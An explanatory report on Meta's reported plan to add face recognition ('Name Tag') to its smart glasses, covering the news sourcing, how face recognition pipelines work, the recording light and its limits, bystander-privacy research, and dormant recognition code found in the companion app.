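# Meta's plan for facial recognition in its smart glasses ("Name Tag")

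## What was reported, and what face recognition is

Name Tag is Meta's internal name for a face recognition feature planned for its smart glasses. The wearer would look at someone, and Meta's AI assistant would supply that person's name and some information about them. Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, sells the glasses mainly under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. Kashmir Hill, Kalley Huang and Mike Isaac of The New York Times reported the plan on 13 February 2026 in *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition Technology to Its Smart Glasses*. They wrote that the feature could arrive as soon as that year. The article also ran in syndication, for example in the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026).

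### The report and its sources

The reporters relied on four people involved with the plans, none of whom had permission to discuss them publicly, and on an internal document from May 2025 that the Times viewed. The document came from Reality Labs, the Meta division that works on the glasses and other hardware. According to the Times, Meta had been discussing since early 2025 how to release a feature that carried "safety and privacy risks". The document described releasing Name Tag first to attendees of a conference for blind people and then to the general public. It also described the political moment as favorable for a launch. Meta did not release the feature at the conference in 2025.

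Some claims in the article come from fewer than four people. Three of the four said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants face recognition to set the glasses apart from competitors' devices and to make the assistant more useful. Two said that Meta was still exploring whom the system should recognize, with options ranging from the wearer's own connections on a Meta platform to strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Two said that the feature would not let a wearer look up just anyone. The article's best-supported claim is therefore that Meta was working toward a release. It has less support for its claims about the design, which matters most to bystanders, the people the glasses' camera can see who have not agreed to it.

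Some of the reporting comes from named sources. Mike Buckley, who runs the accessibility company Be My Eyes, told the Times that he had talked with Meta "for a year" about glasses that recognize faces for people with little or no sight. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, knew of no specific plan to offer the glasses to attendees at the group's July 2026 conference, though he would support one. Meta did not deny the plan in the statement that the reporters quote. It said it was "still thinking through options" and would take a thoughtful approach "if and before we roll anything out". The Information, a technology publication, had already reported the renewed work in 2025. Meta had considered face recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but pulled back over technical difficulties and ethical concerns.

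Stronger confirmation came five months later, when Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that the company was exploring face identification for the glasses (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Bosworth said that blind people most often ask to know who is in the room with them, and that veterans with brain injuries ask for help remembering whom they are talking to. He described the feature as recognizing people the wearer already knows, without a central database of faces. This is narrower than the range of options in the February report, but he was mostly describing what users have asked for, and the remarks Hutchinson quotes don't commit Meta to the narrower design.

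In February 2026, Meta had a plan for a feature with a working name, a division responsible for it, an intended first audience and a hoped-for release year. No one has reported a final decision. The reporters warned that the plans could change, Meta had not settled whose faces the system would recognize, and the "if" in its statement left open whether it would release the feature at all. Meta had not released the feature, so no wearer could get a stranger's name from a Meta product. The headlines "Meta to add facial recognition technology" and "Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses" make it sound as if the company had decided, although Hutchinson describes it as only "considering" the feature in the first sentence under the second headline.

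As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that Meta has released Name Tag. In June, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) described unreleased face recognition code in the glasses' companion phone app. The feature did not appear to be active, and Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. Meta removed the code within days, according to *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In August, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) described a newly published Meta patent for a system that would recognize the people around a wearer and assemble video highlights of the evening, though companies patent many things they never sell. The Associated Press's account of Meta's September product conference lists no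 face recognition among the new features. In late October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about the glasses and gave Meta until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Their inquiry concerns allegations about images that the glasses already capture and that Meta uses to train AI models, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

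### The glasses

Smart glasses such as Meta's are "often indistinguishable from regular glasses", according to *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (2026), an introduction by Senator Markey's office to an earlier letter from three senators. A typical pair of Meta's glasses has a forward-facing camera, several microphones and small speakers near the ears. The wearer can take photos and video, listen to music, make calls and talk to Meta's AI assistant, which can also answer questions about what is in the camera's view. The wearer has to activate the glasses before asking the assistant a question or taking a picture. A small white LED on the frame, the recording light, shows other people that the camera is recording.

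The glasses' main functions need the Meta AI app, a companion phone app that the wearer uses to set up the glasses and manage what they record. This matters for Name Tag because face recognition takes computing power and data storage, and a phone has far more room for both than a glasses frame does.

On 3 December 2026, Meta announced a separate palm-sized device for its AI agent in *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026). The menu on its website that day listed four families of glasses: Meta Glasses, Ray-Ban Meta, Oakley Meta and Meta Ray-Ban Display. Only the Display has a screen, a small one set into a lens, where the wearer could read a name. On the other models, the assistant would presumably have to speak the name into the wearer's ear.

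Meta's range of smart glasses has grown quickly. *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), the Associated Press report on the September conference, said that the third generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses had gone on sale from $449, and that Meta expected to offer more than 100 options across its Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta lines by the end of the year. Meta also announced Ray-Ban Meta Audio, from $349, which has speakers and the assistant but records no video. Without a camera, it could not run Name Tag. Meta is also working to bring Muse, the agent it launched in September, to the glasses, so the software that would announce a name may not be the assistant the Times was referring to in February.

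Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. Pero (2026), in *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*, argued that the Ray-Ban name has been crucial because almost everyone is comfortable with it, which is not true of Meta's. Pero wrote this in June 2026, just after Meta released several new pairs without Ray-Ban branding.

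EssilorLuxottica said it sold more than 7 million pairs of the glasses in 2025, a figure the Times included in its report. Some of those pairs may not be in daily use, and the figure excludes sales in 2026. If Meta delivered Name Tag as a software update to existing models, the feature could reach millions of people who had bought their glasses to play music and record holiday videos.

### From a picture to a name

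Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with others it has stored. Most current systems work in five steps.

Face recognition begins with detection, in which the software scans the image for regions that look like faces and draws a rectangle around each one. A phone's camera app does this when it puts a square around a face to focus on it. This step does not identify whose face it is.

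The software next aligns the face. People tilt their heads and stand at different distances, so two pictures of one person can differ more than pictures of two people in the same pose. The software locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points fall in roughly the same places in every picture.

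A neural network then converts the cropped picture into a faceprint, a list of often several hundred numbers (also called an embedding or a template). A neural network is a program that gets its behavior from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers train this one on photographs of a great many people, adjusting it until two photographs of the same person yield similar lists and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones. The numbers are useful only as a whole, and no single one stands for the width of a nose or the color of an eye. A well-trained network also works on people who weren't in its training photographs, so an operator can add a new person with as few as one photograph.

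In enrollment, the operator stores a person's faceprint with their name. The set of named faceprints is called the gallery. A faceprint doesn't contain a name, so a system can name only people who are in its gallery or in another gallery it can access.

The fourth step is comparison. A common measure of how alike two faceprints *a* and *b* are is the cosine similarity,

s(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

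where *n* is the number of entries and ‖a‖ is the length of the list treated as an arrow in space, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that faceprints had three entries instead of hundreds, that the gallery held two people, and that the camera had just produced the faceprint (0.8, 0.6, 0). All three arrows in this example have length 1, so the formula reduces to multiplying matching entries and adding up.

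| Person in the gallery | Stored faceprint | Similarity to the new face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Ben | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36 |

Two photographs of Ana will never give exactly the same numbers, because the light, her expression and her age all change. The last step is therefore the match threshold, a number somebody has to choose to set how similar two faces must be to count as a match. With a threshold of 0.7 the system reports Ana, but with a threshold of 0.97 it reports nobody, even if the face really is Ana's. A low threshold can easily cause the opposite mistake. If Ana is no longer in the gallery and the threshold is 0.3, the system identifies her as Ben, the only remaining candidate, because his score of 0.36 is above the threshold.

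No threshold removes both kinds of mistake. Raising the threshold produces fewer wrong names but more failures to recognize people who are in the gallery, and lowering it does the reverse. Where to set it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and who is harmed.

### Verification and identification

The same five steps can serve two different purposes. In verification, the software checks one face against one claimed identity and returns yes or no. At an automatic passport gate, for example, the traveler claims an identity by presenting a passport, and the gate compares the traveler's face with the photograph stored in the passport's chip. If *x* is the new faceprint, *c* the faceprint of the claimed person and *t* the threshold, the gate opens when s(x, c) ≥ t.

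In identification, the software searches the whole gallery for a face's owner, without anyone first claiming an identity. It computes s(x, g) for every stored faceprint *g*, picks the highest score, and returns the name that goes with it if the score reaches *t*. Otherwise it returns no match. Many people have used such a system on Facebook, which could suggest which friends were in an uploaded group photo. The company shut that system down in 2021, saying that it wanted to find "the right balance" for a technology that raised privacy and legal concerns, according to the Times.

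Identification gets harder as the gallery grows. A passport gate makes one comparison per traveler, while a search through a gallery of a thousand people makes a thousand, and each comparison is another chance for the wrong person to score above the threshold. A threshold that works well for a gate can therefore be far too loose for a large gallery.

A phone that unlocks to its owner's face is doing verification. The owner enrolled on purpose, usually by turning their head in front of the phone for a few seconds, and the gallery holds only that person (some phones allow a second appearance). Conditions are good because the owner holds the phone at arm's length, looks at it and wants it to work. If the phone fails to recognize them, they type a passcode. The phone stays locked when a stranger picks it up, and it can't identify the stranger because the gallery contains nobody else.

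Glasses that name the person in front of the wearer perform identification. Unlike face unlock on a phone, this involves measuring the face of someone other than the user. That person may be walking, half turned away or in poor light, and may not know it is happening. The wearer receives a name, possibly with further information. If the name is wrong, the wearer has no passcode to fall back on and may believe it, while the misidentified person may never find out. Hutchinson confusingly calls the planned function "Face ID", which is also Apple's name for the feature that unlocks an iPhone. Being comfortable with Face ID on a phone does not mean accepting face recognition in another person's glasses.

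In 2024, two Harvard students identified strangers on the Boston subway by streaming video from a pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to software that used PimEyes, a commercial service for finding other pictures of a face online. Their project, called I-XRAY, could also find phone numbers and home addresses, according to Android Authority's *Meta could soon bring facial recognition to its smart glasses* (2026). The students said they would not release it. Meta's glasses had no face recognition of their own at the time, so outside services did all the work of turning the pictures into names. The hardware was already good enough, at least for a demonstration, so whom a feature like Name Tag can identify depends heavily on the gallery that Meta connects to it.

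The feature would still be identification if its gallery held only people the wearer knows, as Bosworth described. This restriction would reduce the number of comparisons and keep strangers' names out of the results. But the software must compute a passer-by's faceprint and compare it with the stored ones before it can tell that the person isn't in the gallery. If a wearer scanned a room for three friends, the software would measure every face it found there. Whether it then discards or keeps the strangers' faceprints is a separate design choice, and users couldn't tell which Meta had chosen from a name tag that appears only over friends.

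## How the glasses see a face, and what bystanders can notice

Name Tag would need a picture of a face from the glasses' camera before it could name anyone. On today's models, the wearer starts the capture by pressing a button on the frame or telling Meta's assistant to take a photo or video, according to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*. The wearer can also ask the assistant about something in view, such as a sign in Italian or an unfamiliar houseplant, and the glasses then take a picture so the assistant can answer.

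### Where the pictures go

When the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, it stays on the glasses until the companion app imports it into the phone's photo collection. Nobody else can see it unless the wearer shares it, according to Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair*.

When the wearer asks the assistant a question, the glasses send a picture to Meta's cloud, where AI software processes it, and the assistant speaks the answer. Meta says on its privacy page that it does not save these pictures to the wearer's "gallery", meaning their saved photos, not a set of faceprints. The wearer can still look up the request, the picture and the response in the app, according to a Meta help page. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that contractors may sometimes review material that wearers share with Meta AI, after filtering meant to remove identifying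 information.

Meta also says that it automatically blurs faces and license plates in the pictures it uses to answer questions. A well-blurred face is of little use for computing a faceprint, so for Name Tag, Meta would have to compute the faceprint before blurring the face or skip the blurring. According to Horne, the unreleased code in the companion app came with face recognition models that ran on the wearer's phone. A face might therefore not have to reach Meta's cloud.

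One command can also produce many pictures. In May 2026, Meta began offering autocapture to wearers in its early access program in the United States and Canada, according to Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026). After the wearer says "Hey Meta, start autocapture", the software takes a continuous series of low-resolution pictures, checks them for a moment worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a soccer goal, and then records a video clip, as Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* describes. Meta says on its privacy page that the glasses are active only on the wearer's command, but with autocapture that command starts a session in which the software takes pictures without further commands.

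Bystanders have few signs that someone is using the glasses. Someone who takes a photo with a phone usually has to hold it up, while a wearer only has to touch the frame or speak. Since March 2026, wearers of some models in the United States and Canada can say "Hey Meta" once and then keep asking questions without repeating it, according to Meta's release notes. A bystander who hears "who makes that jacket?" might reasonably think the wearer is talking to a friend. The answer comes through small speakers next to the wearer's ears.

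### The recording light

This leaves the recording light as the main signal to other people. It blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking throughout a video. PPC Land's *Meta blocks camera on AI glasses if LED light is destroyed* reports that the light has no off switch and that Meta says it tested the brightness so that people can see the light in daytime. Meta decided against a shutter sound for bystanders, which it considers impractical at a distance, and pointed out that laptop cameras also use a light.

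Critics doubt that the light alerts bystanders well enough. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some people don't know what it means and others can't see it well in daylight. It also doesn't alert bystanders who are looking the other way or who are blind. Its failure to alert blind people is awkward for Meta, which mentions them more often than any other group as beneficiaries of face recognition.

Some owners have also disabled the light in order to film covertly, and a small trade grew up around doing this for others. Meta has responded with two software updates:

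| Date announced (2026) | What makes the camera shut off |
| --- | --- |
| Before July | Something covers the light when the wearer tries to record |
| 7 July | The glasses detect that someone has damaged or altered the light |
| 27 August | Something covers the light at any point during a recording |

The July update is mandatory and also shuts off the cameras of glasses that owners had already altered, according to *Meta Just Locked Down the Privacy Light* (Reeves, 2026). It covers second-generation Ray-Ban glasses and Meta's newer lines, so older pairs may still lack the protection. The August update targeted what Schoon (2026), in *Meta Ray-Ban update will block the most obvious loophole*, considered the simplest remaining trick. Meta also removes ads for disabling the light, bans the accounts behind them and takes legal action against sellers.

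*Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* (Kashif, 2026) probably goes too far in saying that nobody can now tamper with the light without affecting the camera. *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check From the Start of a Recording* (Kuo, 2026) mentions an August Engadget report of a cheap workaround that the glasses did not detect. Kuo's more general point is that the glasses check themselves while held by the person who may want to defeat the check. Kuo contrasts this with an Apple patent application in which a protected processor plays a sound when the camera is in use, and a separate microphone confirms that the sound played. Alex Himel, Meta's vice president of augmented reality, said that only "a tiny minority" of people try to get around the protections. That may well be right, but Meta gave no count of tampering attempts when it announced the July update.

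A more basic problem for Name Tag than tampering is that the light signals recording, not identification. A bystander who sees it blink can't tell whether the wearer is filming a street musician or looking up the people in the crowd. MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) noted that the glasses give no visual signal when the wearer asks the assistant about the surroundings.

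Meta made this choice on purpose. Its paper *Bystander Privacy* (2026) argues that people in a restaurant may want to know if someone photographs them, because the photographer may share the picture, while someone who asks the glasses to translate a menu has no intention of saving or sharing an image. This argument is reasonable for menus but much weaker for Name Tag, where the wearer's question would be about the bystander. The bystander would care about the answer, which the wearer gets whether or not anyone saves the picture. If Meta treated a request for a name like any other question to the assistant, the light would stay off while the glasses identified someone. Meta has not announced what signal, if any, Name Tag would give.

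Some institutions no longer rely on the light. New York's state courts banned glasses with recording devices from all of their roughly 1,240 courthouses, effective 20 July 2026, Reeves reported. The ban includes prescription glasses and applies even when the glasses aren't recording.

### Super sensing

Meta is also working on glasses that would run cameras and sensors continually, without a command for each picture, to keep a record of the wearer's day, much as AI note takers summarize video meetings. Meta calls this "super sensing" internally. Three people involved with the plans described them to the Times, according to the reprint in the Oman Observer. Face recognition would be a key feature. In the Times's example, the glasses would remind wearers of a task when they saw a colleague.

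Because the colleague could appear at any time, the software would have to check every face in picture after picture, including that of a courier who walked down the same corridor. A bystander might notice a wearer looking at them and asking Name Tag a question, but with super sensing, even the wearer might not be aware that the glasses had just checked someone's face.

The light would matter more here than on current glasses, since bystanders would have few other ways to notice the capture. Zuckerberg has questioned whether the light should stay on during super sensing or whether the glasses should use some other signal, according to one person involved. This is thin evidence, and it doesn't show that he has decided to turn the light off.

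In July 2026, two days after Meta announced that it would shut off cameras with damaged lights, the Financial Times reported that Meta had built prototypes of "super sensing" glasses that collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds. At one photo every five seconds, a pair would take 720 an hour. In their accounts of the report, MacRumors wrote that Meta's executives don't want the light on, while Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that executives had discussed leaving it off and that the plans could change.

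In one proposed design, Meta would keep neither the photos nor the audio. Software would extract metadata, meaning information about what the glasses saw and heard, and upload only that for Meta's AI to search. Supporters argue that this is better for privacy, and it would prevent some harms, such as a leak of embarrassing photos. But metadata could also record that a certain person was in a certain café at noon, which may be worse than a photo for someone who doesn't want to be tracked. Whether the design protects bystanders depends on whether the metadata would include names or faceprints.

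Reeves gave the reported timing for two new devices as late 2026 or early 2027. According to MacRumors, Meta might also be able to turn the features on in existing glasses with a software update. Meta told Fortune that it doesn't comment on internal prototypes, and that both wearers and the people around them need to love its glasses.

### The August 2026 patent

Meta's patent filing on video highlights, published on 13 August 2026, describes related software that would make a clip whenever someone it had identified did something, such as picking up an object or walking around, as Cox reported. One of the filing's examples is a dinner party.

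Meta already sells part of this in Autocapture, which also makes highlight videos. Meta's examples of what Autocapture picks out are events and objects, like the birthday cake, and not particular people. The filing adds identification, which would let the software select moments by who is in them. This is useful to a host who wants a video of their friends.

The filing is evidence that people at Meta worked out how such a system could operate, and that the company thought the idea was worth paying to try to protect. It is weak evidence about what Meta will sell. An inventor can get a US patent without building a working device, and large companies often file to keep an idea away from competitors or to have something to bargain with. A filing also doesn't commit the company to a release date or to the details it describes. This one probably isn't a response to the debate about Name Tag, because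 the US patent office usually publishes an application about 18 months after it is first filed.

### What bystanders want

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far wearers and bystanders disagree about camera glasses. The study surveyed 525 people in China, 232 as current or potential wearers and 293 as bystanders. It described six situations, which combined three kinds of place (public, semi-public, and private or sensitive) with two kinds of relationship (strangers and acquaintances). It asked bystanders what information and protection they expected, and wearers what they were willing to provide.

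Bystanders wanted more than wearers were willing to give, most clearly when it came to control over sharing and being asked for consent before recording. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), meaning that gaps at least that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys if the two groups actually agreed. In sensitive settings, 65 to 90 percent of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves.

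These answers are about imagined situations, and people often do less than they say they would. Attitudes in China may also differ from those in the countries where Meta sells most of its glasses. The survey was about camera glasses in general, so it can't show how people would react to glasses they knew could name them, though knowing this probably wouldn't make them more relaxed.

The researchers then interviewed 20 people in pairs, each made up of a human-computer interaction researcher and an experienced user, and had them rate twelve protective technologies. Each approach had a drawback. Signals that bystanders can't miss also interrupt the conversation. Tools that let bystanders refuse put the work of refusing on them. Automatic protection takes control away from the wearer, and systems that hold people accountable require them to prove who they are, so they lose some privacy. Wang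 and colleagues concluded that no single method suits every place, and suggested light-touch signals on the street, some form of negotiation in semi-public places, and automatic protection in places like changing rooms.

### Letting bystanders refuse

In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) built a system that lets bystanders signal to a nearby camera that they want their faces blurred. The device blurs them before it stores or sends the video. The system doesn't need to know who the bystanders are, so they don't have to provide a faceprint to have their faces blurred.

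The researchers tried three kinds of signal. The simplest is a swipe of the hand across the face, in one direction to ask for the blur and in the other to cancel it. The bystander can also carry a small LED that flashes a coded message, or a tag that uses ultra-wideband, a radio technology that measures distance and direction precisely. The device checks that the signal comes from close to the face it applies to, so one person can't easily change the setting for another.

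In tests on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone, the hand gesture took effect in about 0.16 seconds but worked only within three meters. The radio tag worked in any light and with several people at once, but took about two seconds. That delay matters more for face recognition than for a holiday video, because a recognition system may need only one good frame. The phone processed 30 frames a second, so about 60 would go by before the blur appeared.

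The bystander has to notice the glasses and know the gesture, or carry a tag everywhere. The maker of the glasses also has to cooperate, because the signals have no effect on a camera that doesn't run BLINDSPOT. To protect anyone from Name Tag, Meta would also have to blur the bystander's face before the face recognition software processed it.

### Hiding everyone by default

Umair, Dev and colleagues' *MIRAGE* (2026) hides everyone by default and can restore a bystander's image if they consent. It covers the whole body because software can also recognize people by their clothes, their shape and the way they walk. A protected program on the glasses puts a grey rectangle over each person before any app can access the video. It also encrypts the original image of each person, and a trusted third party releases the key only after authorization. Meanwhile, a cloud service can replace the rectangles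 with artificial people who make roughly the same movements, so the video is still worth watching.

Umair and colleagues tested this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer that stood in for the processor in a pair of glasses. The program found about 98 percent of the people in the test images, and it can't hide the ones it misses. When the researchers tried to recognize people from the rectangles alone, their software was right 10.86 percent of the time, about the same as the 11.12 percent they measured for guessing.

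The movement data that the system sends to the cloud revealed more. Software trained to recognize people by their walk was right 90.25 percent of the time on the original data and 26.20 percent on the disguised data. The researchers report that the disguise removes 72.5 percent of the attacker's advantage over guessing, which implies that guessing would be right about 2 percent of the time. An attacker with the disguised data would therefore still do far better than guessing.

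MIRAGE requires much less of bystanders than BLINDSPOT does, at least until they want to appear in the video, but it requires more of everyone else. The manufacturer has to build in the protected program, and somebody has to run the trusted third party. The wearer doesn't have to agree to each blur, but the design assumes that the wearer hasn't broken into the glasses' hardware or software, and the history of the recording light suggests that some would try. The researchers took the consent step from an earlier system and did not test it again. Although MIRAGE is meant to hide bystanders, it computes and encrypts a faceprint of each person it tracks, presumably so that people can later be matched to their recordings.

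Meta has a reason not to adopt something like MIRAGE, which would cover the faces Name Tag needs to see. It could use both only if it limited Name Tag to people who had already agreed to it.

### Detecting the glasses

Nearby Glasses, an app for Android and iOS by Yves Jeanrenaud, can already warn bystanders when smart glasses from Meta or Snap are close, without help from Meta or the wearer. The app detects the Bluetooth signals that the glasses send to communicate with other devices, according to *Meta vs. privacy*, an article by the cybersecurity company Kaspersky. Kaspersky suggests that the app could be particularly helpful for people at high risk, such as stalking survivors.

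The app sometimes gives false alarms. Kaspersky doesn't explain why, but Bluetooth signals often identify a device's manufacturer more clearly than its exact model, so another product from the same company, such as a virtual reality headset, could plausibly set it off. Meta's new audio glasses, which have no camera, might do so too. Even a correct alert means only that a pair of glasses is within Bluetooth range, possibly in the next room. The app can't detect whether the camera is on, and it wouldn't be able to detect that the wearer had just asked for someone's name.

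## How the app's code turned a face into a name

By June 2026, much of the software that Name Tag would need was already on customers' phones. In *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, the security researcher Buchodi (2026) took apart version 273.0.0.21 of the Android companion app. The app contained three AI models for processing faces, a database for storing faceprints, a search tool for comparing them and an alert to tell the wearer about a match. Buchodi used an ordinary account, on which the feature was switched off.

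Anyone can download an Android app and unpack it. The instructions inside are hard to read, but file and folder names often survive, as does the on-screen text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used static analysis, which means examining a program without running it, to confirm that the app contained face recognition code. Buchodi also ran the code, so Buchodi's post is better evidence of whether the parts worked together.

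The three models take up about 100 megabytes. NMLML, Meta's system for delivering model files, sends them to the phone in the ExecuTorch format, which lets a phone run a neural network without a server. SCRFD finds the faces in a picture, KPSAligner crops and straightens each face, and SFace turns the result into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers.

SCRFD and SFace are also the names of methods that academic researchers have published. The papers explain how models of this kind work and how much computing they need, but the file names don't prove that Meta followed the papers closely, and in at least one respect it didn't.

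### Finding the face

A person across a room may take up only a few dozen pixels in a picture. Software can find small faces by working on a very large picture, but this takes a lot of computing. An earlier detector called TinaFace needed about a trillion multiplications and additions for a picture 1,650 pixels long. *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) presents SCRFD, a detector designed to work well on small pictures of 640 by 480 pixels. Shrinking the pictures to that size cut TinaFace's work to 173 billion operations, but its average precision on the hardest test faces fell from 93.0 to 81.4 percent. Average precision reaches 100 percent only if the detector finds every face without false alarms.

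SCRFD covers the picture with three grids of points, spaced 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. At each point, the network places two square boxes, which range from 16 pixels wide on the finest grid to 512 on the coarsest. It scores how likely each box is to contain a face and adjusts its edges to fit. A 640 × 480 pixel picture has 80 × 60 = 4,800 points on the finest grid, 40 × 30 = 1,200 on the middle one and 20 × 15 = 300 on the coarsest. With two boxes at each point, the network checks 12,600 boxes. Several usually overlap on the same face, so detectors normally keep the one with the best score and drop the others.

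Guo and colleagues made two changes to help the network detect small faces. In their test collection, 79 percent of the faces were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels once the pictures had shrunk to the standard size. They therefore gave the network more small faces to learn from by cutting larger sections out of the training pictures before scaling them down. To find a better way to divide the computing among the parts of the network, they also trained 320 randomly chosen designs that needed about the same amount of computing and looked at what the best ones had in common. For a detector limited to 2.5 billion operations, the good designs did most of their computing in the early layers, where the network still has fine detail from the picture. Together, the changes raised that detector's score on the hardest faces from 67.3 to 77.9 percent.

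The researchers built versions for different amounts of computing. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up a network.

| Version | Parameters | Operations per picture | Score on easy faces | Score on hard faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCRFD-0.5GF | 0.57 million | 0.5 billion | 90.6% | 68.5% |
| SCRFD-2.5GF | 0.67 million | 2.5 billion | 93.8% | 77.9% |
| SCRFD-10GF | 3.86 million | 10 billion | 95.2% | 83.1% |
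| SCRFD-34GF | 9.80 million | 34 billion | 96.1% | 85.3% |

At four bytes per parameter, the two smallest versions would need less than 3 megabytes each and the largest about 39. If Meta used one of the small designs, which would make sense on a phone, the detector would account for very little of the 100 megabytes. The smallest version is much worse than the largest at detecting hard faces but only slightly worse at detecting easy ones, most of which are more than 32 pixels wide. Name Tag would mostly need to detect easy faces, since a wearer is more likely to want the name of someone nearby than of someone far away.

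A detector can also put a box around something that isn't a face, such as a pattern in the wallpaper. Guo and colleagues note that real systems need precision above 98 percent to avoid frequent false alarms. When they applied that requirement, the score of the 2.5-billion-operation version on the hardest faces fell to 53.7 percent. Anyone who builds such a system has to choose between missing some faces and sending some false detections to the next model.

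### Straightening the face

"KPS" in KPSAligner probably stands for "key points", a common term for facial landmarks. Alignment is mostly geometry. Suppose one eye is at (100, 120) and the other at (140, 150), measured in pixels. The second eye is 40 pixels to the side of the first and 30 pixels lower. The distance between them is √(40² + 30²) = 50 pixels, and the line through them is tilted by about 37 degrees. If the next model requires level eyes 35 pixels apart, the software rotates the picture by that angle and shrinks it to 35/50, or 70 percent, of its size.

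With more than two landmarks, usually no single rotation and scaling will put them all exactly where they should be, so the software picks the one that comes closest overall. This corrects for a head tilted toward one shoulder, but it can't do much about a head turned sideways, because half the face is missing from the picture.

### Turning the face into numbers

The SFace model produces the faceprints that make recognition possible. *SFace* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train a network to do this. During training, each person in the photo collection has a target arrow. Each photograph's faceprint is also an arrow, and the training program adjusts the network so that this arrow moves toward the target for the person in the photograph and away from everyone else's.

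The difficulty is that training collections contain mistakes. By one estimate that the researchers cite, between 9.3 and 13 percent of the labels in a widely used collection of celebrity photographs called CASIA-WebFace are wrong. If the program moves every photograph as close as possible to its target, it will also move a mislabeled picture of one actor close to the target for another. Zhong and colleagues therefore made the pull fade once a photograph is reasonably near its target, and the push fade once it is far enough from the others. If θ is the angle between a photograph's arrow and a target, the factors that control the pull and the push are

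pull(θ) = s / (1 + e^(−k(θ − a))) and push(θ) = s / (1 + e^(k(θ − b))).

Here *s* sets the maximum strength, and *k* sets how suddenly the force fades. The angles at which it has dropped to half are *a* and *b*. The researchers used *s* = 64 and *k* = 80, and in one of their settings *a* was 0.9 radians (about 52 degrees) and *b* was 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees). With these values, the pull factor is above 98 percent of its maximum when a photograph is three degrees outside the 52-degree mark, and below 2 percent when it is three degrees inside.

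At the start of training, photographs are about 90 degrees from their targets. Correctly labeled ones move closer fairly quickly because they resemble the person's other photographs. Mislabeled ones tend to move more slowly, and the training does less to close the remaining distance. After training on about 490,000 photographs of 10,572 people, correctly labeled photographs averaged 39.7 degrees from their targets and mislabeled ones 47.3 degrees. The targets for different people were almost exactly 90 degrees apart.

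Meta's model produces 2,048 numbers for each face, while the published networks that Zhong and colleagues trained produce 512. More numbers give a network more room to tell people apart. If faceprints had *n* numbers and pointed in random directions, the cosine similarity between two of them would typically be about 1/√*n* away from zero, or 0.044 for 512 numbers and 0.022 for 2,048. Real faceprints aren't random, though, and the extra numbers help only if training makes good use of them.

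The faces used to train the network also matter. Zhong and colleagues caution that celebrities in web collections may look quite different from the people a system has to recognize in daily life. A model file doesn't show whose faces its makers used to train it.

### Comparing two faceprints

Buchodi found that the app compares faceprints by cosine similarity, the measure introduced earlier. It is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is easiest to see with arrows that have only two entries. The arrows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1. Their cosine similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and they are only about 16 degrees apart. The cosine similarity of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, and they are at right angles.

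The angles that Zhong and colleagues measured convert to similarities in the same way. A correctly labeled photograph is 39.7 degrees from its target, which is a similarity of about 0.77. The targets for different people have a similarity of about 0.

The app would compare a new photograph with a stored faceprint rather than with an ideal target, which lowers the similarity. Two photographs of one person may each be 40 degrees from the target but in different directions, perhaps because one has bad lighting and the other shows a new beard. If those directions are at right angles, the similarity between the photographs is 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.59, and a match threshold of 0.7 would reject the pair. This example uses averages from training photographs, so the similarity would probably be even lower for people the network hasn't learned from.

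Comparing faceprints takes very little computing. If the stored arrows all have length 1, one comparison needs 2,048 multiplications, so checking a gallery of a thousand people needs about two million. The smallest SCRFD version uses about 508 million operations just to find the faces in one picture, which is enough arithmetic to compare a face with roughly 248,000 stored faceprints. A phone could search far more faces than those of a wearer's friends, so if Meta limited the gallery to friends, it would be by choice.

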